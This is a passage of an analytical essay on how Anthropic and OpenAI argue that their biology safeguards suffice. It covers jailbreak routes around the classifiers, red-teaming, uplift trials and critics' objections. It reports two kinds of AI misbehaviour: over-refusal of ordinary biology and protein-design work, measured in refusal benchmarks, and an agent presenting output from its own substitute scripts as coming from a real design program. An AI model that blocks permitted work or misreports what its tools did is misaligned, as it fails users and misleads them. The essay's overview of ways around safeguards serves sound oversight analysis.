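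The available evidence gives the premise some support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that people who spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, against 25% for people who had only the internet. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Brief access clearly improved the plans, but a novice would probably have had to return to the model to fix them. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI similarly thought the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist, because the model still made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back months.

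This support will weaken as models make fewer errors. An estimate that a novice needs "dozens of queries" may also be too high for an agent, even if it was right for a chat model. SecureBio's virologists told OpenAI that ChatGPT agent could complete more parts of a complicated request in one interaction than earlier models could. Anthropic has said it will watch for changes in how long a novice needs access, and will reconsider the safeguards before putting an existing model into a new kind of product.

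### What Anthropic counts as enough protection

Anthropic acknowledges that the ASL-3 requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model has more than one reasonable interpretation. Anthropic interprets it to mean that the company must identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain and use these weapons, and put significant obstacles on those routes. Under this interpretation, it does not have to guard against every unlikely route, and its safeguards do not have to be completely effective on the likely ones.

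Anthropic defends this interpretation partly by pointing to the wording of its policy. The policy requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would be unnecessary if Anthropic had expected its defences never to fail. It also calls for "proportional" measures, and Anthropic thinks the burden of much stricter ones would outweigh their benefit. When the company made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it says it aimed to end that. Anthropic sets no numerical target because nobody has solid statistics for calculating the risk.

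It is reasonable to interpret "robust" as posing significant obstacles, but one of the policy's more specific criteria seems stricter. It calls for red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. An obstacle can be significant without making success highly unlikely. The choice of interpretation matters because Anthropic was judging its own compliance.

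### Seven ways around the safeguards

Anthropic considered seven ways in which an attacker might still get substantial help, and gave reasons for thinking that each posed little risk.

| What the attacker does | Why Anthropic thinks the risk is low |
|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks should be rare, usually weaken the answers, and last only until Anthropic repairs the system |
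| Finds a private universal jailbreak | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online |
| Gets a private jailbreak from someone else | The seller would need buyers who all kept it secret, and the purchase itself could expose the attacker |
| Exploits a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys |
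| Steals the model's weights | Security controls make theft very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| Uses a copy that someone else has stolen and released | The thief would have to spread the copy without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down |
| Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this |

Anthropic considers a public jailbreak the most likely way around its safeguards, since people can easily find jailbreaks for most models that lack classifiers like its own. It expects few people to look for a jailbreak that defeats these classifiers, because the classifiers block a small range of uses and legitimate users can apply for an exemption. It also expects the system to become harder to attack over time, because it has found that training against one kind of jailbreak can help against others.

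The argument about harmless-looking questions is weaker, because Anthropic's intention to block them is not evidence that the classifiers do so. Anthropic also concedes that its protection is lower against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against approaches to these weapons that it has not focused on. It thinks these threats are less likely but isn't sure.

### What "one day in five to ten" means for a long project

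In 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. It published no calculation, so the figure is best treated as a judgement about how often jailbreaks will appear and how quickly the company can fix them. If only one is public at a time, the relationship is:

share of days with a working jailbreak = days needed for a repair ÷ days between new jailbreaks

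If a new public jailbreak appears every fifty days and Anthropic takes five days to repair the weakness, a working jailbreak is available one day in ten. The share is the same if one appears every ten days and the repair takes one day. At that rate, a 90-day project would have a working jailbreak for about 9 days, and a six-month project for about 18. If one were available one day in five, those figures would double to 18 and 36.

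These gaps would be a real obstacle for a novice who needed advice whenever an experiment went wrong. With five open days in every fifty, that person might wait 45 days for the next opening, then have to learn a new jailbreak and risk detection again. But a patient novice could save up questions for the next opening. Nine days is ample time to ask forty questions, and a 90-day project would include at least one opening under either pattern.

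The estimate is therefore reassuring only if the novice needs to keep returning to the model for help with problems that arise while trying its advice. If one good session is enough, the novice only has to wait for a day when the model's help is available.

The estimate also leaves out private jailbreaks. Anthropic expected public jailbreaks to degrade the model's answers somewhat, which would reduce the risk further. It said that if its output classifiers ever went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat like a jailbreak being available, but worse. It expected such failures to be rare.

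### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI based its case for ChatGPT agent on three claims:

- Robustness: with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm through the pathways in OpenAI's threat model.
- Enforcement: if the model gives dangerous help and the monitors fail to block it, OpenAI will detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm.
- Access control: additional security further reduces the risk that someone steals a helpful-only version of the model.

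OpenAI's robustness claim, taken literally, is stronger than Anthropic's. But later in the same system card, OpenAI acknowledges that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It argues only that this risk is "sufficiently minimized", because finding one will be hard, users who try may be banned or reported to the police, and OpenAI expects to discover and fix jailbreaks that become public. OpenAI's evidence could support only this weaker claim.

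The enforcement claim also depends on the user's project taking a long time. If someone has to return to the model week after week, OpenAI can ban them before they finish, but a ban is too late if they got a usable plan in one session.

OpenAI lists four remaining risks and explains why it accepts them. The first is that some high-risk material may get through, because experts do not fully agree on which dual-use content is dangerous and the company's policy therefore has grey areas. OpenAI considers this risk low because the policy is more likely to block harmless questions than to allow harmful ones.

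Users might also ask for dangerous information piece by piece, perhaps across several sessions. OpenAI responds that novices gained no significant uplift in its own test. But participants had only 60 minutes to complete each quiz, and OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. The test could not measure what someone might piece together over several weeks, the period OpenAI's threat model describes.

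The other two risks come from fragments of blocked content, which may appear briefly while the agent works, and from the trusted access programme. OpenAI cites no test for its view that the fragments are unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm. It calls the risk from trusted access minimal because of its vetting, but it was still building the programme, so it was predicting how well the vetting would work.

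OpenAI promised to revisit its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort if conditions changed. One example it gave was a change in the number or regulation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

### What Anthropic kept and changed in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 report repeated the premise about persistent guidance almost word for word. Nine months after launching Opus 4, the company still had no confident view on whether a single session could be enough. It nevertheless rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

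In Anthropic's experience, public jailbreaks had been available less often than the estimated one day in five to ten. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its threat-intelligence work had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or it had failed to get into the places where people might share them. Bounty hunters and outside red-teamers had found some, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. If jailbreaks like these became public, slower repairs would increase the share of days on which a novice could use one.

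Anthropic gave less priority to offline monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough. It therefore relies more on its bug bounty, outside testers and threat intelligence to detect attacks that its real-time classifiers miss. It had raised the bounty's top payment from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were actively taking part.

The list of threat variants had grown to eight, one of them redacted. In 2025 Anthropic had called it unlikely that attackers would find a private universal jailbreak on their own. It now called this "plausible", though it noted that extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number. It called misuse of a trusted customer's exemption "unlikely, though not implausible". By then, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and Anthropic expected to grant more over time.

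The standard that Anthropic was trying to meet had also changed. Its new policy recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. This seems more demanding than a requirement for significant obstacles, because it concerns the effect on risk. But it is also less binding, because Anthropic promises to "strive to advance these recommendations" without committing to follow them unilaterally, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic judged in February that it met this recommendation.

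Anthropic has since come to have less doubt that its models are dangerous. It concluded that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for helping novices with known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment. It relied on similar safeguards for that model and kept the same risk rating. According to Webull, by its August 2026 risk report Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold, and it rated the risk from known weapons as low, a step above February's rating.

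The August report also disclosed a failure that none of the seven original variants describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers were still not running on this traffic in February, when Anthropic published its count of exemptions: the life sciences company, a government product and a few hundred other users.

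Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. The gap shows that part of the protection could be missing for eleven months without anyone having to defeat it, though it doesn't show that members of the public could get round the classifiers, because it was in the feedback platforms. Outsiders know about the failure because Anthropic reported it, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to.

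Some newer evidence also indicates that Anthropic catches people who misuse its models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts and described five cases involving dual-use biological research. These cases show that Anthropic can detect some worrying use, but not how much it misses. Fox Business describes the people involved as researchers, so the cases are also weak evidence about whether Anthropic would catch a novice.

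KEYT reports that Anthropic said there was evidence its safeguards were working, but that more capable models would need stronger ones. Anthropic also said that recent models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. In 2025 it had expected limited interest in jailbreaks, partly because its classifiers blocked so few uses. Broader restrictions may stop more of the dangerous requests, but they also give more biologists a reason to look for a way around them.

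## Two objections: unproven protection and unproven danger

Some critics accept that the models may be dangerous but doubt that developers have shown their safeguards to be strong enough. Others doubt that an AI model brings a novice much closer to a weapon, because the hard part is laboratory work, and they worry that broad filters will hinder legitimate scientists.

### When safety rests on the safeguards

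Before July 2025, OpenAI's main reason for calling its models safe in biology was that they were not capable enough to be dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) that the agent's launch was the first for which OpenAI relied on its safeguards instead. He called the safeguards "load-bearing", meaning that if they failed, safety would depend on the model being less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

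Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's work was about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and better than any other AI company's, but he found the evidence thin. In OpenAI's own tests, the model's training and the monitor each handled between 84% and 97% of the inputs correctly. He described this as moderately robust and expected sophisticated attackers to succeed more often than the test inputs had. Outside red-teamers had also found weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. Fixing them was good practice, but it meant the red-teaming results came from an earlier version of the system, and Stein-Perlman could not tell how hard the next weakness would be to find.

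He thought OpenAI's weakest assumption was that users would be unable to jailbreak the system persistently. Much of the developers' argument depends on this, because a project's length doesn't stop someone whose jailbreak keeps working.

He also didn't expect bans to help much, since a banned user can open another account. OpenAI says it looks for banned users who come back, so the disagreement is about how often it finds them.

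The claim about security was even harder to assess. OpenAI's system card had one paragraph on protecting the model's weights, and OpenAI did not explicitly say that it met its own High standard for security. Stein-Perlman thought the standard was so vague that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

He also doubted that OpenAI had begun the precaution with the right model. Its o3 model, released in April 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties. OpenAI never explained why a model that scored so well gave novices no meaningful help. If o3 had already crossed the threshold, the full safeguards came about three months late, although OpenAI was running early versions of them on o3 by June.

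Stein-Perlman was a little more generous in a follow-up covering four developers, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a full safety case. He said some companies' protections seemed adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on. That doubt proved justified, since the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms had already begun when he wrote.

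Stein-Perlman does not consider misuse through a company's own service one of the larger risks from AI. He worries more about stolen weights and future models that pursue their own goals. He thinks companies largely know how to prevent misuse, and that in the worst case they could stop offering their models widely. He examines these safeguards partly to find out whether companies' claims are true about a problem he considers comparatively easy.

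OpenAI's best answer to the charge that outsiders cannot check its claims is its work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute began red-teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI says it gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the monitors' written reasoning, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. This is much better access than a critic gets from a system card. But the testing covers safeguards against misuse, so it does not address the complaint about weight security, and the public still learns only what OpenAI and the institute choose to publish.

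When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it wrote that its first implementation of the safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect", which leaves open whether they are already sufficient.

### Developers that write and grade their own rules

Each company wrote its own policy, decided what the vague words meant and judged whether it had complied. Neither had to show an outside authority that its safeguards met the standard. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the newsletter Transformer's remark that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

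A dispute about Anthropic in May 2025 shows why people object to this. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 launched, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had broken that promise, because its current policy did not define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After he published, the company added that its policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that these were missing. By then Anthropic had adopted a looser commitment, which it describes as re-evaluating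 its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards.

The precautionary label makes the dispute harder to settle. One reader asked Lovely whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Read literally, Anthropic may not have broken it. But if a company can apply a level without having "reached" it, the company can easily postpone any promise tied to reaching that level.

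The missing evaluations were probably a minor omission, because Anthropic did have thresholds for the next level, ASL-4, and said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections. Lovely's larger complaint was about how Anthropic removed the promise. The main list of policy changes did not explicitly mention the removal, which readers could find only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic denied that it could change its commitments whenever it liked. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable.

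Lovely later agreed with a reader that another change was more serious. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. Stein-Perlman objected that this exemption probably covered many employees, and that outsiders could get the same access by hacking one of them. He presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one.

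Anthropic called the change minor and argued that stolen weights add little to the risk from amateurs. That is plausible for a lone novice, who is unlikely to steal the weights, but less so if a criminal group steals and publishes them. Stein-Perlman's presumption about the motive remains unproven. Still, rewriting a requirement a week before having to meet it invites that suspicion, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it would have met the earlier version.

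### Why some biosecurity researchers doubt the danger

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks people have made this mistake before. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she notes that since the 1980s commentators have predicted that each new technology, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. She argues that access to technology has never been the main obstacle to making them.

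Her argument depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot fully put into words. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax programme. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's trained staff could not produce it until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years, bringing the total to five. A novice with a chatbot has written instructions, perhaps better ones than the factory had, but no experienced designers to work with.

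She thinks AI's ability to troubleshoot does not remove this barrier. A beginner cannot tell when the model's advice is wrong, and correct advice still has to be adapted to local equipment and materials. Some of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams and is lost when they break up. A weapons project also has many stages that require different skills, and people who assess AI tend to study only the first stage. She doesn't call AI harmless, but she wants regulators to wait for evidence of what scientists can actually do with it, and meanwhile to rely more on export controls and treaty inspections.

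Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reached a similar view in *Tacit Knowledge* after interviewing working biologists. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. Students may need more than 50 attempts to get some basic liquid handling right. She also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages.

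Olvera criticises most of the tests for measuring textbook knowledge when the outcome depends on physical work. This is a problem for both sides, because such tests will also give no warning if AI does begin to supply practical skill. Even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually supply it.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher who takes the risk more seriously, answers this by pointing to the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialties, while the best models scored about 45%. He suggests that if tacit knowledge is the barrier, models already have more of it than the experts.

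The two sides use the term differently. The virology test covers know-how that rarely appears in print but that an expert could write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this narrow definition because it leaves out manual skill and a team's collective knowledge. The test score therefore shows that a model can give better advice than many specialists, but not how much a beginner could do with that advice. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that a randomised laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no statistically significant overall benefit to novices, though there were signs of help on individual steps.

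The historical cases also have limits. Workers at Stepnogorsk were trying to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale, which a small group would not need to do. One of Olvera's readers, who had worked with DNA, thought she slightly exaggerated how delicate the work is, and doubted that Aum's "freakish incompetence" would be repeated. The reader considered a 1984 attack in Oregon by followers of the guru Rajneesh more methodical. That attack made hundreds of people ill but killed nobody, so it fell well short of the catastrophes OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

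A middle position, set out in a University of Cambridge discussion, is that the added risk from AI may not be transformative, but AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated. This seems the best reading of the evidence. The sceptics have shown that a high test score is far from enough to produce a weapon, but not that good advice at every step makes no difference to the novices whom both thresholds describe.

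The developers reply that they never claimed proof. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) thought releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would still have been "deeply irresponsible." By August 2026, Anthropic was making a stronger claim, writing in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

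### What the filters cost researchers

Acting before there is proof is easier to defend when the precaution causes little disruption. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) still described its ASL-3 measures as narrowly focused, and complaints from that year were mostly about odd incidents. For example, one reader of Stein-Perlman's follow-up described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped mid-sentence, apparently because the setting included genetically engineered characters.

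The complaints became more serious in 2026. SC Media reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, filed more than 30 reports in April that the company's filters had blocked harmless content. The blocked work included computational structural biology, ordinary programming and cybersecurity teaching, so biology filters were only part of the problem.

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 in June. The system sent blocked requests to a less capable Claude model, so users usually got an answer, though a weaker one. Silicon Canals listed questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and "What are mitochondria" among those diverted. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, said this happened at the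 start of nearly every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!" Blocking all biology would not explain diverting a greeting, so this looks like a fault.

Anthropic defended the policy by arguing that Fable 5 was useful for many things besides biology and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed its release by weeks or months. On 7 August it announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own testing. Everyday medical and educational questions should now mostly get through. But the system still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

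Complaints show that a problem exists but not how common it is. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it occurs, using 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions that differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Each model received every version five times. For five of the 19 models, the table gives the share of attempts each one refused.

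| Model | Ordinary human protein | Serious pathogen | Most tightly regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

These rates are far above the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic reported for its newest classifier design, but the figures are compatible because very few Claude users design proteins. A filter can affect almost no users overall and still make the product useless to a particular profession.

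Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells the versions apart by subtracting the share of ordinary requests it refuses from the share of the most tightly regulated requests it refuses. Opus 4.6 scores 0.67, Opus 4.7 scores 0.23, and Grok 4.20 scores highest at 0.79. Their conclusion that Opus 4.7 blocked more legitimate work without detecting more danger goes a little too far, because Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the highest-risk group, so the test could not record an improvement. The prompts also contained no jailbreaks, and a filter that also blocks requests close to the dangerous ones may be harder to get around. Grok's result still shows that a model can refuse most high-risk requests while answering most ordinary ones, at least when nobody is trying to trick it.

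Mistaken refusals do more harm with agents, since one blocked step can end a long task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had examined the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

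Comparing the two halves is slightly unfair to the filters, because the researchers chose routine tasks that sounded risky, and hazardous tasks that did not. They also say a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Both benchmarks come from companies that work on AI for biology and would gain from looser filters.

SecureBio is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have used its expertise in assessing the danger. In *BioTIER*, its researchers say that some models are too permissive and others too strict, and they attribute both problems to poor targeting. They propose that models refuse a very small set of catastrophic topics to all general users, open a wider set of dual-use topics to verified scientists, and answer everything else. On this view, a developer can take the danger seriously and still consider it a defect when a model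 refuses a vaccine question.

### The four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about what the agent adds. OpenAI treated it as one more small gain that might have put its models past the threshold, while Stein-Perlman suspects that an earlier model had already crossed it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would ask which stage of a weapons project the agent speeds up, and whether the benefit lasts beyond that stage.

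The critics also disagree about how well blocking works. Stein-Perlman wants better evidence that the classifiers would stop a determined attacker, while those who doubt the danger care more about how many harmless requests they block.

If companies could vet accounts well, they would keep out dangerous users and let biologists back in. This will be difficult because a scientist and a would-be attacker could ask many of the same questions, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out. Nikki Teran of NTI, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI's precaution in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, but she too asked how the company would vet researchers and how quickly it would catch malicious users.

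Finally, an agent takes actions as well as answering questions, and it is unclear whether safeguards designed for dangerous text also cover what it does on a user's behalf. Olvera thinks someone who paid a commercial laboratory to do part of the work would still face the remaining steps. But she expects automated laboratories to take over more of the skilled work whose difficulty now protects us, and an agent that could use them would weaken the sceptics' main argument.

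## Does an agent product give ordinary users more dangerous ability?

OpenAI's precaution and the sceptics' doubts about it both depend on how much dangerous ability an agent gives an ordinary user, and the published results seem to support both sides. Models outscore virologists on written tests. But novices using ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's quizzes as novices using a search engine, and nearly all the beginners in a long laboratory trial failed to finish the work, with or without AI. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the written tests compared models with experts, while the other two studies compared novices who had AI with novices who didn't.

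Suppose a novice scores 30% on a planning task with a search engine, 50% with a chat model and 55% with an agent, while a skilled tester can get 80% from the same model. The chat model adds 20 points over web search, and the agent adds 5 more. The model could supply another 25, but the novice doesn't know how to get them. Anyone who hears only about the 80% will overestimate what the novice can do. But a better agent could give the novice some of the missing 25 points, which people may not realise if they hear only about the 5-point gain.

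The most direct way to measure what an agent adds would be to give one group of novices the agent and another group the same model without its tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside researchers who have published longer trials ran other comparisons, so much of the evidence on agents is indirect.

### What the agent could do that o3 could not

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. To see whether searching would let it answer questions that o3 could not, they picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, along with easier ones as a check.

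On 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did no better than o3. It answered the easy questions and failed the hard ones. SecureBio also gave it ten questions from a harder test, World-Class Biology, choosing ones that depend on finding a particular publication or combining several. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the agent performed only about as well as o3 on tasks where gathering sources did not help much.

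Ten questions is a small sample, and an agent with o3's 15% chance of answering each one correctly would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also chosen questions on which o3 did badly, so another model of equal ability might have looked a little better by comparison. And ChatGPT agent combined a new model with new tools, so even a real improvement may not have come from the tools.

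While SecureBio was testing the agent on 20 questions about human pathogens and molecular biology, a fault apparently stopped it from running its long chains of searches, reasoning and code. It began answering after a single step of reasoning that usually lasted about 15 seconds, and it scored below o3 on those questions. The scores don't measure how well the working product performs, but they are a rough clue that the agent owed much of its performance to working at length with its tools, rather than simply to its model knowing more biology.

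SecureBio gave the agent practical tasks on a computer, with mixed results. The agent scored perfectly in nearly every run of a task that required code to design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. It partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But it could not install a specialised program for designing proteins, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it had come from the real program.

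RAND, an American research organisation, points out that specialised biological design tools normally need an expert to run them, and that agents may let people without that expertise use them. ChatGPT agent did not make this possible in SecureBio's test, and a novice would have struggled to notice that the results were fake.

Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, so obscure publications were easier to reach. The agent could provide background, an experimental design, protocols and practical help in response to a single request, so a novice would have less need to know what to ask next.

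OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its answers to knowledge questions as close to a specialist's. It did worse on agentic tasks, such as working with biological design tools, where it sometimes gave incomplete responses or had technical glitches. On average, the experts scored its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

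The experts thought the agent could reduce days of research to minutes, and that it would particularly help graduate students and researchers moving from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the ability to spot the model's mistakes, which could waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts therefore expected the agent to be most useful to people somewhat more skilled than the novices described in OpenAI's High threshold.

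These were opinions from a few short sessions, and nobody watched a real novice use the product. Together with SecureBio's tests, they make it likely that the agent was better than o3 at finding and assembling information, but they give little reason to think it was better at the reasoning that comes afterwards. For someone with months to spend, some of that benefit is only saved time. But without the agent, a beginner might never find the one paper that answers a question.

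### OpenAI's quizzes for novices

Few developers had published a trial of novice uplift when ChatGPT agent launched. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July survey of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, listed a trial at only one, Anthropic. OpenAI published its own trial that month.

OpenAI recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, one about a toxin and one about anthrax. Each person had the agent for one quiz and only ordinary resources, such as search engines, for the other. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were.

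OpenAI published the average scores with their 95% margins of error. From these it is possible to work out an effect size, which compares the difference between two groups with the usual spread of scores within them:

spread in a group ≈ margin of error × √(number of people) ÷ 1.96

effect size = (average with agent − average without) ÷ combined spread

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Combined spread | Effect size |
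|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | 22.7 points | 0.26 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | 27.1 points | −0.03 |

With an effect size of 0.26, the average person using the agent would outscore about 60% of the people without it, compared with 50% if the agent had no effect. OpenAI designed the study around an effect size of 0.6, which it called large. At that size, the average user would outscore about 73%.

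OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6, found no evidence that it was (p-values of 0.95 and 0.99), and concluded that the agent had no large effect. But a lack of evidence that the effect is above 0.6 does not show that it is below 0.6. Testing whether it is below 0.6 gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the anthrax quiz, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect, and about 0.05 for the toxin quiz, which is borderline.

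Neither quiz rules out a smaller benefit. The margins of error range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15 on the toxin quiz, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on the anthrax quiz. A 15-point gain would put the score a third above the search-only group's.

The time limit probably also reduced the agent's advantage. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long questions, which left four to six minutes per answer. A product that runs long chains of searches needs more time than that to perform at its best.

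The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with early safeguards. A low score could mean that the agent could not help much or that it refused to. The trial is therefore more relevant to whether OpenAI's protections worked than to how dangerous the underlying model was.

### Anthropic's two-day planning trial

In Anthropic's own trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic removed the safeguards, so refusals should have mattered much less. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only the internet. The others also had Claude with extended thinking and the research tools on Claude.ai, a setup closer to an agent than to plain chat.

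The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's 25%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 also reports that the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42%, or 1.7 times the internet group's score, and gives margins of 11 to 13 points for the three averages.

Anthropic had decided that an increase of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an increase of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic does not explain what its margins of error represent, but on either of the usual interpretations, the true increase could easily have been above 2.8.

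The upper threshold was less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial. It required five times the internet group's score, but that group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, which was impossible too if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore help show that a model was safe, but not that it was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard.

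The trial showed a difference between the models that a written test did not. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 and the older Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. But Sonnet 3.7 had multiplied participants' planning scores by only about 1.5, less than Opus 4 did. Both comparisons are rough, and Anthropic considers the grading of the questions unreliable. Still, the newer model seems to have become more useful to people without doing better on the written questions, as one would expect if part of the improvement was in tool use and multi-step work.

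Anthropic's and OpenAI's trials differed in too many ways besides safeguards for a comparison to show that safeguards reduce a large benefit to almost none. The participants used different models for different tasks, and Anthropic's had up to two days while OpenAI's had an hour.

### Beginners in a laboratory

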